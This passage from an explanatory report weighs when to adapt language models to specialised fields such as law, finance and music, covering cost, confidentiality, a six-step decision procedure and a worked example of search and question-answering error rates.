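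Cost is the stronger argument for Olava, but only at high volume. Olava costs $0.018 per contract when a company processes contracts in batches on its own hardware, and $0.147 when it processes them one at a time. The cheapest general model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, costs $0.149. Batch processing therefore saves about $0.13 per contract, while processing contracts one at a time saves almost nothing. If building and maintaining a specialised model cost $50,000 a year (an invented figure), a company would need to process about 380,000 contracts a year in batches to break even.

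Legal research tools have a smaller advantage. According to *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the testing company Vals AI gave 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialised tools in October 2025. The test did not include the market leaders. Mondaq calls the overall difference relatively small, but the legal tools led by six points on authoritativeness, which matters to lawyers who have to check the answers.

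Confidentiality can also determine which model to use. Stammbach and Henderson note that anything a public defender sends to a commercial model might lose its legal protection from disclosure. Such an office can realistically use only a small model on its own computers, so it needs to know whether adaptation improves that model.

### The decision in steps

The comparisons suggest the following order of work:

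1. Name the component and the kind of knowledge it needs. A search encoder needs word meanings, while an assistant needs facts and perhaps theory. If the knowledge is private or newer than the model's training data, adaptation is required, usually by retrieval, because no general model can have it.
2. Decide how many errors are acceptable, then test the model on a few hundred cases from real use, with a no-input control where it applies. If the model stays within the limit on every category that matters, leave it alone. If not, go on to the next step.
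3. Test the next larger general-purpose model, with a prompt written for it. If it stays within the limit, use it. Adaptation is required if it fails, or if it is too expensive or slow, or can't have access to the data.
4. Try the cheapest remedy that fits the errors, such as definitions, retrieval, a calculation tool or solved examples in the prompt. Further training is required if the errors continue even when the model has the right material in front of it, or if the remedy makes each request too slow or expensive.
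5. Compare the adapted system with the model it was made from, both inside and outside the field. Keep the adaptation if the gain is larger than chance and the losses are tolerable.
6. Repeat the test when a new general-purpose model appears. Drop the adaptation if the new model does as well without it.

The limit in step 2 should apply to each category separately. The fine-tuned ModernBERT makes few errors on bombings, so a researcher can use it to count them by country, but it found only 40 of 154 hijackings, which is too few for a researcher who studies those. ConfliBERT found 98, which is still low enough that someone should check the reports by hand.

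A team can do steps 3 and 4 in either order when the missing knowledge is a plain fact. In *MUST-RAG*, a small model with retrieval did better than a larger one on questions about artists. A larger model is more useful when the errors come from reasoning, as with He and colleagues' financial documents. If the task depends on a convention, the easiest thing to try is writing the rule in the prompt. Where thousands of labelled examples already exist, as in the terrorism database, fine-tuning a small encoder takes so little effort that a team might as well do it straight away.

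Training tends to cause the losses that step 5 checks for. Fine-tuned encoders have become worse at general search, and MuCPT's music training lowered its score on general exams. But the loss can be negligible. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 71.6 on the general test MMLU before training on German law and 71.0 after.

Harm from adaptation is easier to miss when it occurs inside the field. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) found that financial training pushed a model's summaries towards standard financial storylines, and that extra training on numbers did not necessarily reduce invented content. A terminology test would not detect these problems. The team should check the adapted model's free-form writing against the source documents, and should not leave the judging to one of the models being compared. When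 Feng and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the medical answers, it markedly favoured its own.

Step 6 matters because a specialised model does not improve when newer base models come out. Dianjin-R1 improved on its base, Qwen2.5, but then fell far behind Qwen3. The team can still reuse its test set and training examples with a newer model.

### A worked example

Suppose a music service receives 100,000 searches and 10,000 questions a day. The error rates in this example come from published tests, but the volumes and the way they are divided are invented, so the totals illustrate the calculation and don't predict a real service's results.

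The search component is a text encoder, which has to represent the meanings of musical words. Suppose 60,000 of the searches use the same words as the catalogue's tags, such as "slow acoustic folk", and 40,000 use other words, such as "songs for driving home in the rain". Epure and colleagues' tests at Deezer give a miss rate for each kind, where a miss means that the right list of tags did not rank in the top ten. The first column uses their test on requests rewritten from MusicCaps captions, and the second uses their test on the Million Song Dataset, where requests and tags had fewer words in common.

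| Method | Missed, shared words | Missed, other words | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| General encoder trained on web search | 49.3% | 79.3% | 61,300 |
| Word matching | 22.3% | 69.4% | 41,140 |
| The same encoder, trained further on music | 29.9% | 52.1% | 38,780 |
| Word matching for shared words, trained encoder for the rest | 22.3% | 52.1% | 34,220 |

The general encoder clearly fails, but that alone doesn't justify training it. Word matching removes about 20,000 misses a day and needs no training. Replacing word matching with the music-trained encoder would remove only about 2,400 more. If more than about 70% of searches used the catalogue's words, the trained encoder on its own would do worse than word matching. If the service can send each search to the better method, it gains most, with about 6,900 fewer misses than with word matching alone.

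Before training anything, the service should try a larger general-purpose encoder and add a definition to each tag. Nobody appears to have published results for current large encoders on these two tests, so the service has to run them itself. Training is required if searches worded differently from the tags still return more bad results than the service's limit. The real number of bad results would be lower than in the table, because several songs can suit one request.

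The question-answering assistant is a generative model that needs facts. Suppose the service's documents cover 8,000 of the daily questions but not the other 2,000. The error rates for the covered questions are those that Kwon and colleagues measured on facts about artists, and the rates for the others come from the TrustMus results in *MUST-RAG*.

| Assistant | Wrong, covered | Wrong, not covered | Wrong answers a day |
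|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 64.2% | 6,164 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 47.0% | 3,548 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval (and a reranker for covered questions) | 7.8% | 59.2% | 1,808 |

If the service can accept at most 1,000 wrong answers a day, all three set-ups fail. The larger model alone is not enough, so the service needs retrieval. If the gains matched those that *MUST-RAG* reports, training the small model to use the retrieved passages better would prevent only about 46 wrong answers a day.

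About two thirds of the remaining errors are on questions that the documents don't cover. Adding documents for half of those questions would cut the total number of errors from 1,808 to about 1,290. Also switching to GPT-4o with retrieval, which was wrong on 4.6% of the artist questions, would cut it to about 880, assuming that retrieval doesn't change GPT-4o's results on the questions that remain uncovered. The assistant would therefore meet the limit with a larger model, retrieval and better documents, without training.

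These rates come from multiple-choice questions, so an assistant that writes its own answers would make more mistakes. GPT-4o is also old by now. The service should repeat the test with its own questions and a current model before it pays for the extra documents. It should test again when it considers the next model.
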